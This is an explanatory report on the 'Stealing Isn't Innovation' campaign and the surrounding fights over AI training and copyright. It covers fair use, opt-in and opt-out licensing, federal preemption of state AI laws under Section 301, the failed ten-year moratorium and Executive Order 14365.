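# The "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign's demands on AI training, and the fight over state AI laws

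## How AI training meets copyright, and how federal law overrides state law

The "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign concerns the use of creative work to train generative AI, software that produces text, images, music or video on request. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creators' unions, trade bodies and industry groups, launched it in January 2026 with three demands: licensing of the works that AI companies train on, a "healthy enforcement environment", and a right for creators to keep their work out of training. President Donald Trump had signed Executive Order 14365 (the December order) on 11 December 2025. It directs federal agencies to act against state laws on AI.

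These events belong to two separate disputes. The first is over whether copyright law requires a company to get permission before training a model on someone's book or song. Copyright in the United States is federal law, so Congress and the federal courts decide that question. The second is over whether states may pass their own AI laws. The disputes overlap because a provision of the Copyright Act, in force since long before generative AI existed, limits what states can do for authors.

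### Where developers make copies

A generative model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples, called training data, through the model, measures how far the results are from the expected ones, and adjusts the weights slightly. To train on a novel, a developer needs a copy of it and in practice makes several, as the U.S. Copyright Office explained in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025).

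Copying starts when developers collect material, either with automated crawlers or from ready-made collections such as Common Crawl, an archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Some have used pirate libraries. The Pile, a dataset used to train several language models, included 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Developers then filter out poor material, convert formats, merge collections and remove clutter such as "next" buttons, sometimes along with the author's name. A committee of the California State Assembly described much the same sequence, ending with "tokenizing", or cutting text into the short fragments that a language model processes. Developers make further copies along the way. The finished Pile holds some documents more than once because its makers deliberately drew on favoured sources more often.

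During training, the developer copies the dataset again to faster storage, and the system loads works into memory in batches. The Copyright Act covers only copies that persist for "more than transitory duration". The files on disk clearly meet that test, but whether the copies in memory do depends on how long they last. One appeals court found no copy where a system buffered television programmes for no more than 1.2 seconds at a time. Another found a copy where software stayed in memory long enough for a technician to diagnose faults.

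Finally, the model's weights may also be a copy, which is the most disputed point. Models sometimes memorise training data. One image model, given only the name "Ann Graham Lotz", produced a near-identical version of a portrait it was trained on. The U.S. Copyright Office saw a strong argument that the weights in such cases contain a copy of the work, and that copying the weights therefore copies the work too. If a model has retained no substantial expression from a work, its weights do not infringe that work's copyright.

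Copying a book to train a model is a separate issue from what the model later produces. Suppose a developer downloads Raymond Chandler's *The Big Sleep*, trains a chatbot on it, deletes the file, and releases the chatbot, which never repeats a sentence of the book. The developer has still copied the novel. If the chatbot did recite a chapter, Chandler's estate would have a further complaint about the output. Filters that block such output don't undo the original copying, although they matter a good deal to the developer's defence.

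### The reproduction right and fair use

The Copyright Act gives the owner of a work the exclusive rights to reproduce it, distribute it, perform it in public and adapt it, among others. AI training mainly involves the right to reproduce. An owner who sues has to prove a valid copyright and the copying of original parts of the work. Most of those who addressed copying in comments to the U.S. Copyright Office agreed, or did not dispute, that building a dataset involves reproduction in the legal sense.

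The argument is mostly about fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Fair use is a defence, so the developer has to prove it. Courts weigh four statutory factors together, case by case, without a formula. The discussion below applies all four to *The Big Sleep*, an example the U.S. Copyright Office used.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. A court considers whether the copying serves a new purpose ("transformative" use) or one much like the original's, and whether the user profits without paying the customary price. A model that translates emails and corrects grammar serves a different purpose from Chandler's novel, and in the Office's view, training a general model on a large, varied dataset "will often be transformative". Training a model to write detective stories for Chandler's readers would be modestly transformative at best. Knowingly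 using a pirated copy should count against the developer but not settle the case.

The next factor is the nature of the work. Fiction is near the core of what copyright protects, so using a novel weighs against the developer more than using a software manual would. The developer's case is slightly stronger because the novel is already published. Several commenters noted that this factor rarely has much effect on the final decision.

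The third factor is the amount used. Training usually takes the whole novel, which counts against the developer, but courts have excused copying entire books when the purpose required it. In the *Google Books* case, a federal appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of complete books for a search tool that showed a searcher at most three snippets of a book, each about an eighth of a page. The U.S. Copyright Office thought copying whole works was harder to justify for generative AI, because a search tool only gives information about the books, while a generative model can do more. Still, a developer is better placed if its chatbot cannot be made to reproduce Chandler's text.

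The last factor is the effect on the market for the work, which the Supreme Court has called "undoubtedly the single most important element of fair use". The estate can lose sales if a chatbot recites the novel. It can also lose a licence fee if the novel is used for training without a licence, but this reasoning risks being circular, because a fee is lost only if the use needed permission in the first place. Courts therefore count only licensing markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. The newest theory is market dilution, which holds that large numbers of machine-written books harm human authors even if no single book copies theirs. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted this theory, while admitting that it was in "uncharted territory", and gave the example of thousands of AI-generated romance novels reducing sales of the human-written ones used to train the model. Meta,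 which develops its own models, had argued that competition from new works of the same type is not a harm that copyright addresses.

AI companies often liken training to a person reading. The Copyright Office rejected the comparison because a student cannot copy every book in a library for the sake of education, and no person retains perfect copies or writes at a machine's speed. The investment firm a16z warned that copyright liability would end or badly hamper AI development, while the Association of American Publishers said that a fair use ruling would force authors to subsidise that development.

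None of this binds a judge, but the law firm Manatt expected the report to carry some persuasive authority in the dozens of lawsuits then pending. According to Manatt's note, *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*, the Office issued the report on 9 May 2025 in an unusual "pre-publication" form, less than 24 hours before the dismissal of its head, Shira Perlmutter.

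### Licence, opt-in and opt-out

A developer who doesn't want to rely on fair use can get a licence, which is the rights holder's permission to use a work on stated terms, usually for payment. Bloomberg Government's *Copyright Law Set to Govern AI Under Trump's Executive Order* points out that a licence is a complete defence to a claim over reproduction. The defence applies only if the developer keeps to the licence's terms.

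Opt-in and opt-out rules differ in what they allow when a copyright holder has neither agreed nor objected, which is likely to be the usual case when a dataset holds millions of works. If a developer wants to train on a novel, an opt-in rule bars it from using the book until the novelist agrees, while an opt-out rule lets it use the book until the novelist objects. Once the novelist has said no, both rules forbid the training.

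An opt-out also makes the novelist responsible for objecting. One common method is robots.txt, a website file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. The novelist can add one to a personal site but not to a bookseller's or a pirate's, and the file may also hide the book from search engines. An objection made after training comes late, and rights holders told the U.S. Copyright Office that they knew of no technology that could remove whole works from a trained model at scale. Supporters answered that an opt-out would let a wider range of developers build models openly and would bring American law closer to European Union law, which already includes one.

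American copyright law is nominally opt-in, since any use within the owner's exclusive rights requires consent unless an exception such as fair use applies. If training is fair use, the developer needs no consent, and an author's refusal does not by itself change that, though some commenters thought that ignoring a refusal might count against the developer. A refusal could therefore carry less weight under fair use than under a statute that required developers to honor opt-outs. The U.S. Copyright Office called an opt-out inconsistent with the basic principle of consent, but added that if Congress created an exception for training, an opt-out would at least preserve some power to refuse or bargain.

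### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so it can displace state law, which is called preemption. *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), divides preemption into two main types. In express preemption, a statute explicitly bars states from legislating on some matter. In implied preemption, courts infer the same result from the statute's structure and purpose. They may find that federal rules fill a whole field, or that a state law conflicts with federal law, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Congress's purpose is the "ultimate touchstone" for both types. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, but it has applied that presumption unevenly.

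*Association of American Publishers, Inc. v. Frosh* (2022) is a clear case of conflict preemption in copyright. It concerned a Maryland law requiring any publisher that licensed ebooks to the public to offer them to the state's public libraries on "reasonable terms". The state defended the law as a regulation of unfair trade practices. Judge Deborah Boardman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland held that the law frustrated the purposes of the Copyright Act, and that its "salutary legislative purpose" played no role in the analysis, as Publishers Weekly reported in *Court Blocks Maryland's Library E-book Law*. The court made the finding final in June 2022 (U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, 2022).

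An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. As Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, the President generally cannot preempt state law alone, and the December order does not purport to. An order can direct the Justice Department to sue a state, but the Department must then persuade a judge that the state law violates the Constitution, a federal statute or a valid federal regulation, and the order itself is none of these. Congress could displace many state AI laws by passing a statute that expressly preempts them.

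### Section 301 of the Copyright Act

Congress wrote a clause overriding state law into the copyright statute half a century ago. Section 301 of title 17 of the U.S. Code (2018), which has applied since 1 January 1978, reserves to federal law all rights "equivalent to any of the exclusive rights within the general scope of copyright" and denies anyone such a right under state law.

Under the two-part test in the U.S. Department of Justice's legal guidance page *Copyright Law*, federal law overrides a state rule if the rule covers the kind of material that copyright covers and grants a right equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights. To decide whether the rights are equivalent, courts look for an "extra element" that makes the state claim qualitatively different from a copyright claim. According to *How NY Courts Find Copyright Preemption of State Law Claims* (Soocher, 2021), courts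 typically find one in breach-of-contract claims but disagree about other claims, such as conversion (wrongly treating someone's property as one's own).

Suppose a state required any developer who trains on a novel to pay the novelist a fee. Copyright covers novels, and the fee would be for copying, which the reproduction right already controls. The state would be creating a second reproduction right, which section 301 forbids. Calling the payment something else is unlikely to help. The publisher Ziff Davis argued under state common law that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on its works without paying, and Judge Sidney Stein held the claim preempted, as Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) recounts.

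Contracts offer a narrow way around federal preemption. In March 2026 a federal court in California held that copyright law did not preempt the contract and tort claims that Reddit, the discussion site, had brought against the AI developer Anthropic over training (Crowell & Moring, *Northern District Of California Court Holds State Tort And Contract Claims Not Preempted*, 2026). The court sent the case back to state court without deciding whether Anthropic was liable. Perkins Coie's *Does Copyright Law Preempt Contractual Provisions Imposing AI-Related Usage* warns that contract terms may fail if they conflict with the Copyright Act's own limits. A contract also binds only those who agreed to it, so it is little help to a novelist whose book reached the developer through a pirate library.

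States have more room to protect rights that are not equivalent to copyright, because Section 301 does not override them. USLegal's *Federal Preemption* lists this among several exceptions. A person's voice or face is not a work of authorship, so a law against AI imitations of a singer's voice protects something that copyright does not. A claim that is really about copying a recording would face a greater risk of preemption. Disclosure laws also seem to fall outside the wording of Section 301, since a duty to publish what a model was trained on gives nobody control over copying. The risk rises as a state moves towards enforcing copyright itself. Ritti (2025) reported that California's Assembly Bill 412, on copyright and AI training, could fail unless its supporters found a way around Section 301. Mayer Brown (2026) saw the same risk for an Arkansas law on who owns the output of AI systems,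 and for similar Iowa bills that died in committee.

If Congress overrode state AI laws, an author's copyright claim over training would survive because it rests on federal law. But the author could lose the benefit of a state disclosure rule, which may be the only way to find out which books a developer copied.

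## The push against state AI laws in 2025, up to the December executive order

In early 2025, the Trump administration held a public consultation on its AI Action Plan, a strategy for keeping the United States ahead of other countries in AI. AI companies used the consultation to ask the administration to support the view that training on copyrighted work is fair use, and to override state AI laws. Many creators saw these requests as an attempt to get a federal exemption from copyright.

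### What AI companies asked for

OpenAI presented copyright as a matter of national security. In the company's submission of 13 March 2025, Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs, predicted that Chinese developers would have free use of copyrighted data regardless of American law. If American companies lost fair use, Lehane wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Lehane also criticised the European Union's opt-out and a similar British proposal, arguing that they make the supply of data less predictable, particularly for small companies.

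OpenAI's proposals were milder than this language, and it did not ask Congress for a new exemption. It wanted the government to stop other countries from imposing their copyright rules on American firms, to assess how much data those firms could get, and to open up more government data. It also wanted officials to follow the court cases and weigh in "where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk".

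Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) defended fair use and text and data mining exceptions, which allow automated copying for analysis. Google said they spare developers "often highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations with data holders". American law has no text and data mining exception, so creators had some reason to read this as a request for one.

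Meta went further and asked Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use, according to *America crafts an AI action plan* by Platformer, which got the submission from the company. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI* described the same request. Vitale (2025), chief executive of CreativeFuture, a coalition of creative companies and workers, later quoted the industry as asking the government to "clarify" that such training "is unequivocally fair use", whether by executive order, agency report or some other statement. Such a declaration would not have bound judges, but it could have committed the Justice Department to the developers' side in court.

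AI Progress (2025), an advocacy coalition whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also wanted policymakers to affirm that training on publicly available works is fair use. It opposed any statutory licence, under which the law grants permission and the user pays a royalty, arguing that such a scheme would have to handle payments for billions of works, some of them anonymous or unclaimed. It also asked for a ban on government efforts to make companies disclose their datasets, which would have ended training-data transparency laws. It said disclosure would hand confidential know-how to foreign competitors.

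OpenAI and Google asked for less on state law than Congress would soon consider. OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills in the states by early March. It proposed a voluntary federal programme whose members would be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models, the most advanced systems. Google also limited its request to state laws affecting frontier models. OpenAI linked state laws to the dispute over AI training, warning that they could reduce the quality and amount of training data available to American developers. It acknowledged in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress".

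### How creators replied

More than 400 actors, musicians and executives, including Ben Stiller, Paul McCartney and Cate Blanchett, signed a letter to the White House that TheWrap obtained and covered in *Ben Stiller, Aubrey Plaza Among More Than 400 Stars Who Urge Trump*. They accused OpenAI and Google of seeking a "special government exemption", a phrase The A.V. Club quoted in *Hundreds of entertainers sign open letter calling for AI copyright protection*. The phrase fits the requests from Meta and AI Progress better than those from OpenAI and Google. Still, fair use normally depends on the facts of each case, so a declaration covering all training on public works would have worked much like an exemption if courts had accepted it.

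The record labels' trade body, RIAA (2025), replied jointly with nine other organisations, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Musicians. They endorsed the principles of the Human Artistry Campaign, including its opposition to new copyright exemptions for AI developers. They wanted developers to obtain freely negotiated licences before deploying a model. They considered existing copyright law sufficient, though in a footnote they left open the possibility of asking Congress for a new exclusive right over feeding works into AI models.

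The ten organisations also wanted developers to keep records of their training material and publish summaries detailed enough for owners to spot their works. They complained that state laws on voices and likenesses were inconsistent and hard for developers to follow, and they supported a federal law on digital replicas as a "national floor". Creators were therefore open to federal AI rules, but objected to ones that would leave them with less protection.

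The Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents more than two million individual creators, urged the administration to take a "no touch" approach to copyright and leave fair use to the courts, where nearly forty AI lawsuits were then pending. The one exception it wanted was to require developers to disclose the unlicensed works they use. It opposed opt-out systems anywhere, because an owner cannot attach an objection to every copy of a work. A song, for example, may be on a streaming service, in the background of someone else's video and on a website that prints the lyrics.

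Publishers made similar requests. The Association of American Publishers asked the administration to reject broader fair use arguments and condemn training on pirate sites, as Publishers Weekly's *AAP Urges White House to Prioritize Copyright in AI Action Plan* reported. News/Media Alliance (2025), which represents news publishers, pointed to OpenAI's own complaint that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used outputs from OpenAI's products to build its models, apparently in breach of OpenAI's terms.

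Both camps said they were defending existing copyright law, because each expected to win under it. The Copyright Alliance could even quote OpenAI, which had told the U.S. Copyright Office in 2023 that legislative changes would be "premature at this time". The White House ran another consultation in autumn 2025, and *White House RFI responses reveal consensus on venue for AI fair use* (Whitford, 2025) found that groups on both sides agreed that courts should settle the fair use question. They still disagreed about whether the administration should try to influence the courts.

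### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate was considering the bill under a procedure that requires only a simple majority but restricts the bill to budget matters. Senators therefore tied the moratorium to federal money, so a state that enforced its AI laws would have risked losing funds. The first Senate version involved $500 million in new broadband funding, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

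Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the moratorium the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and reported that White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* reports that opponents included state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. The governors opposed the moratorium even though it was part of a Republican president's main legislative project.

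A moratorium on state law would not have affected copyright, but it could have affected performers. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) gave the example of Tennessee, which might have had to stop enforcing its laws on AI-generated deepfakes. The state, home to Nashville's music industry, had extended its likeness law in 2024 to cover imitations of a person's voice.

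Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first negotiated a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, said the compromise would do nothing for children or consumers and called the moratorium "Section 230 on steroids", as IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reported. Section 230 is the federal provision that shields online platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

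The compromise collapsed during an all-night session. Blackburn and Cantwell then sponsored an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 on 1 July, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). Some senators who voted for it did not oppose federal preemption in principle. Cantwell said that removing the clause gave Congress time to write a national framework. Most of the objections were to stopping state enforcement for years with no federal rules in its place.

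### From the Action Plan to the draft order

The administration published the AI Action Plan on 23 July, three weeks after the vote. The plan revived the idea of tying federal money to state law by proposing to deny funds to states with burdensome AI rules, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *The White House's AI Action Plan* notes. It did not address training and fair use. Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* called the omission a "surprising snub" to the AI industry. The plan's 23 pages mention intellectual property once, in a passage about security risks to American AI companies.

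Trump was less reserved at a summit the same day. "You just can't do it, because it's not doable," he said of paying for every book or article a model learns from, and he compared training to a person reading. He also called for "a single federal standard" on the use of copyrighted material, in place of state regulation. Copyright was already federal law, so the remark conflated the dispute over AI training with the one over state AI laws. Officials later told Politico that the administration thought courts should decide whether such training was legal, according to Publishers Weekly's *Trump's AI Action Plan Would Nuke Copyright Law* (2025).

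Even after the clarification, Vitale told the White House in October that copyright "is an opt-in system" and warned against any arrangement that let AI companies use works until the owners objected. She cited OpenAI's video service Sora 2, for which the company had announced an opt-out approach before retreating from it.

In November, House Republican leaders revived preemption with Trump's encouragement, trying to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which often carries measures that would struggle to pass on their own. A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked on 19 November, while the talks continued. Opposition from members of both parties kept preemption out of the defence bill in early December, and Trump signed the order on 11 December.

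### Executive Order 14365, section by section

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has nine short sections. Section 1 gives the reasons for the order. Section 2 states a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework", and officials are to judge state laws against that policy. Sections 3 to 8 assign the work of carrying it out.

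| Section | Who acts | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force | 30 days (10 January 2026) |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation of state AI laws that names the "onerous" ones | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Issue conditions for remaining broadband money | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 5(b) | All federal agencies | Review whether other grants can carry similar conditions | None |
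| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce identifies the onerous laws |
| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Issue a policy statement on deceptive conduct and AI | 90 days (11 March 2026) |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Draft a legislative recommendation | None |

The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. Under the order, it can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment.

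Commerce's evaluation will identify state laws that those lawsuits could challenge. It must at least include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs", and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The disclosure clause is the part of the order closest to the creators' concerns. It does not mention training data, but a developer could argue that a training-data transparency law compels speech. The order also allows Commerce to identify state laws that promote innovation.

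The broadband condition applies to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. A state with an onerous law is to lose eligibility for "non-deployment" funds, the money for purposes other than building networks. Section 5(b) extends a similar condition to discretionary grants, for which agencies choose the recipients. Agencies are to consider whether to limit these grants to states that have no conflicting AI law or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce such a law during the grant period. The Senate had voted down a similar arrangement in July.

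The FCC's chairman has to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. The deadline runs from when Commerce identifies the onerous state laws, so a delay there postpones this step too. The FTC's statement has to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides a state law that requires changes to truthful outputs. The theory is that a developer who obeys such a state law deceives its customers.

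Section 8 requires the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto and the President's science and technology assistant to draft a legislative recommendation for a federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. The recommendation may not propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), on a state's own purchase and use of AI, or on "other topics as shall be determined". Under Section 9, officials must carry out the order consistently with applicable law, and the order gives nobody a right to sue the government.

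### The dispute over the order

The administration gave three reasons for acting. First, fifty sets of state rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. Second, some state laws push ideological bias into models. The administration's only named example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which it said might force a model to give false results. Third, some state laws regulate beyond state borders.

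The point about start-ups is the easiest to accept. A developer usually offers the same model across the country, and a small firm has fewer lawyers to track differences between state laws. The size of the burden is harder to judge. Reason put the number of state AI laws at nearly 100 in July 2025, with nearly 1,000 more proposals pending. Many proposals never pass, and these totals count a law against malicious deepfakes the same as one that dictates how developers build or test a model, even though the second costs most developers far more.

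The legal objection is that an executive order cannot displace state law by itself, as OpenAI had conceded in its footnote on preemption, and that each of the order's indirect methods has a weakness. The interstate commerce argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, rejected a challenge to a California law on pork even though most of the affected farms were in other states. An FTC policy statement explains how the agency interprets its statute but does not bind courts. The FCC regulates communications by wire and radio, and no statute plainly gives it authority over AI models.

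Grant conditions could work faster than lawsuits, because a state may give in before a court rules. But Congress controls federal spending, so an agency needs congressional authority to add its own conditions. The order seems to be written with this limit in mind. It withholds broadband money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law" and directs other agencies to determine whether they can impose conditions at all.

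Republicans were also divided. Florida governor Ron DeSantis said days before the signing that an executive order could not preempt state legislation, though Congress could in theory. Governors who had opposed the moratorium could object more strongly to the order on the same grounds, because the President was acting after Congress had declined to.

### Copyright in the order

The order mentions copyright once, in the first section. Under that section, the national framework should protect children, prevent censorship, safeguard communities and ensure that "copyrights are respected". The carve-outs in section 8 include child safety but not copyright.

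The carve-outs only limit which state laws the recommendation may propose to override, so the omission does not weaken federal copyright. It does matter for state laws that help creators but are not copyright laws, such as those on training-data disclosure and imitations of a performer's voice. Section 8 allowed the recommendation to propose overriding those laws unless the advisers exempted them under "other topics".

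The promise to respect copyrights also does not settle the main dispute, because a record label could take it to mean that developers need licences, while a developer could accept it and still maintain that training is fair use. The order did not adopt Meta's proposal to declare training fair use, and it gave no agency any task on copyright.

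## What the artists asked for in January 2026

### The launch and the signers

On 22 January 2026, creators across the United States filled their social media accounts with images of static. The Authors Guild told its members that day that the Human Artistry Campaign had organised the posts, along with advertisements in newspapers and at bus stations. The slogan was "Stealing Isn't Innovation". *"Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign launches* (2026), the launch statement as printed in Allegro, the magazine of the New York musicians' union, quotes Moiya McTier, a senior advisor to the campaign. She said the static stood for a future "bland and devoid of human creativity" if AI developers carried on as before.

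The New York Times was a partner in the campaign as well as a place to advertise. Writers Guild of Ireland's *Human Artistry Campaign*, a pre-launch call for signatures, announced a full spread in the Times and described the paper and other media organisations as partners. Initiative Urheberrecht's *Stealing isn't innovation!* (2026), a message of support from a German authors' rights body, also mentioned the paper's cooperation. News publishers had a stake in the demands because they too want AI companies to pay for training material.

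The signers included the actors Scarlett Johansson and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the band R.E.M., the singer Cyndi Lauper and the novelists George Saunders, Jonathan Franzen and Jodi Picoult. Cate Blanchett, who had signed the 2025 letter to the White House, signed this one too. Andrea Bartz, the lead plaintiff in the authors' lawsuit that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion in September 2025, was also a signer.

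Reports give different numbers of signers mainly because people kept signing. Engadget's *A-List creatives sign up to fight AI* reported over 700. According to TheWrap's *Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett Among 800 Creatives Condemning Big Tech*, the list started at 700 and passed 800 on the same Thursday, while IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech's Alleged AI Copyright Theft* put it at nearly 800. Four weeks later, two critics of the campaign, Hogg and Garcia (2026), wrote of nearly 1,000 artists in *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic*. The figure of over 1,000 comes from the Copyright Alliance's *A Response to Opposition of the 'Stealing Isn't Innovation' Campaign*, which IPWatchdog published in March, and includes organisations as well as individuals. The Irish notice also mentions more than 1,000 musicians, but these musicians had protested against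 a British proposal the year before.

### The coalition and its founding principles

The coalition began on 16 March 2023 at SXSW, a festival in Austin, Texas, with more than 40 member groups. Its founding press release (Human Artistry Campaign, 2023) lists unions such as SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Musicians, along with trade bodies for record labels, music publishers, book publishers and newspapers. The players' unions of American football, ice hockey and baseball also joined, because AI can imitate athletes as easily as singers. By May 2025 the coalition had more than 180 member organisations in 34 countries. A later membership list in the Human Artistry Campaign's *Core Principles for Artificial Intelligence Applications* also includes two teachers' unions and the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences for publishers.

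Music Business Worldwide's *Human Artistry Campaign* credits the coalition's formation to the RIAA, which represents record labels, and the National Music Publishers' Association. The membership therefore includes both trade bodies for music companies and the unions that bargain with those companies over pay.

The founders agreed on seven principles. The third, on training, requires permission from the copyright owner and "free-market licensing" for any work that developers use to build a model. It also covers "content previously used by any pre-trained AIs they may adopt", so a company that builds a product on someone else's model would need to know that the original developer had licences. Using performers' voices and likenesses also requires consent and payment.

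Under the fourth principle, governments should not create new copyright exemptions that let AI developers use creators' work without permission or payment. Under the sixth, there should be complete records of the works used in training. Under the others, AI is welcome as a tool for artists, purely machine-made output should not receive copyright, and creators should have a say in policymaking.

### Three demands, closely read

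Most of the launch statement describes the harm that unlicensed training does. The requests take up a few sentences and vary in force. The coalition called licensing "one solution" in one paragraph and wrote in another that it "isn't optional". It said a "healthy enforcement environment" would "help to thwart" misinformation, deepfakes and low-quality AI material. It also wrote that creators "must also retain the right to opt out of GenAI training altogether."

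The coalition said licensing agreements should define the permitted uses, pay creators for them, and exclude all others. It also repeated the phrase "free market licensing", which implies a negotiated price rather than a royalty fixed by law. It did not propose a price or a method for setting one. Nor did it say whether developers should deal with each author separately or with a body that licenses many works together, or whether they owe anything for past training.

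The statement is also unclear about who grants the licence. It promises payment to "creators", but the founding principles require permission from the "copyright owner", and in music the creator often doesn't own the copyright. A label that owns a recording can license it for training, and the guitarist who played on it gets a share of the money only if a contract with the label provides for one.

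The coalition argued that licensing is practical because AI companies have already signed many deals, which in its view prove that the companies "know the law and recognize the market". The deals show that a market exists, which helps rights holders under the fourth fair use factor. They are weaker evidence of what the companies believe about the law, because a developer may think that training is fair use and still pay for cleaner files, fresh news or protection from a lawsuit.

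The demand for enforcement is the vaguest. The launch statement uses the phrase once and does not define it. It could refer to the lawsuits that copyright owners can already bring, or to criminal prosecution, the subject of a July 2025 Senate hearing titled *Too Big to Prosecute?*. It could also mean new powers to find out what a developer copied. The Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to Senate leaders, had warned that without state disclosure laws it would be "difficult or impossible to prove this theft has occurred". Both that letter and the coalition's founding principles address disclosure, but the launch statement does not ask for it.

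The demand for an opt-out is the hardest to reconcile with the others. The coalition maintains that developers already need permission to train on a work. If so, an author can stay out of training by withholding permission and needs no separate right to object. "Opt out" also usually refers to an arrangement that many rights holders oppose, in which developers may use a work unless its owner objects. A developer could therefore offer an online objection form and argue that it had met the demand.

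The word "retain" suggests a better reading, in which the coalition seems to want a guarantee that licensing will stay voluntary, so that no law or industry-wide scheme could force authors to accept payment for uses they would rather refuse. This reading fits the third principle, which gives owners "exclusive control" over how others use their work. It also explains how the Copyright Alliance, which opposes opt-out systems anywhere, could support the campaign.

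A right to refuse could still matter in two situations. If the courts rule that training is fair use, a statutory opt-out would restore some power to refuse. And if "creators" means the people who made the work, the right might let a songwriter keep a song out of training even if the publisher that owns it wants to license it. The coalition did not say whether it intended either.

It also did not say what should happen to models that developers have already trained. The word "altogether" might include them, and the founding principle on pre-trained models shows that the coalition had thought about past use. If an opt-out covered existing models, developers without a way to remove whole works from them would have to retrain them, withdraw them or pay compensation. The coalition did not choose among these options.

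### The claims about changing the law

PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* quotes the campaign's website, which accused large technology companies of "trying to change the law" so that they could go on taking artists' work. Meta and AI Progress had each asked in 2025 for an official statement that training is fair use, which is good evidence for the accusation, though neither had succeeded by the launch. The Recording Academy, which runs the Grammy Awards and belongs to the Human Artistry Campaign, had called it a "small yet meaningful victory" that Trump's AI Action Plan did not address the subject.

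The Irish notice went further, saying that some in Congress "are considering proposals that would exempt AI training from copyright", but it named no member of Congress or bill. *Stealing Isn't Innovation*, a post on The Trichordist, a musicians' rights blog in the coalition, instead targeted the White House's "AI czar", Trump's adviser David Sacks, and warned of "retroactive immunity" for AI companies. It did not identify a proposal either.

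*Copyright in Congress*, the Copyright Alliance's review of 2025, mentions no bill that fits the description, though the organisation would have had good reason to publicise one. The review covers only some of the year's bills, so a lesser-known proposal or a private draft may have existed. The Copyright Alliance also ran a letter-writing campaign asking Congress to reject any legislation that would allow unlicensed training, and the campaign cited the wishes of AI companies without naming a bill. A July 2025 letter in the U.S. Senate hearing record likewise attributed the calls for a "blanket exemption" to technology companies and their advocates.

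The existing bills mostly favoured creators. One by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let people sue companies that train on their copyrighted works without clear consent. This would leave the fair use defence "meaningless", according to National Law Review's *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025). The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out whether a developer had used their works. The CLEAR Act, introduced soon after the campaign's launch, would require developers to give notice of copyrighted training material 30 days before a commercial release, according to IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works in AI Training* (2026).

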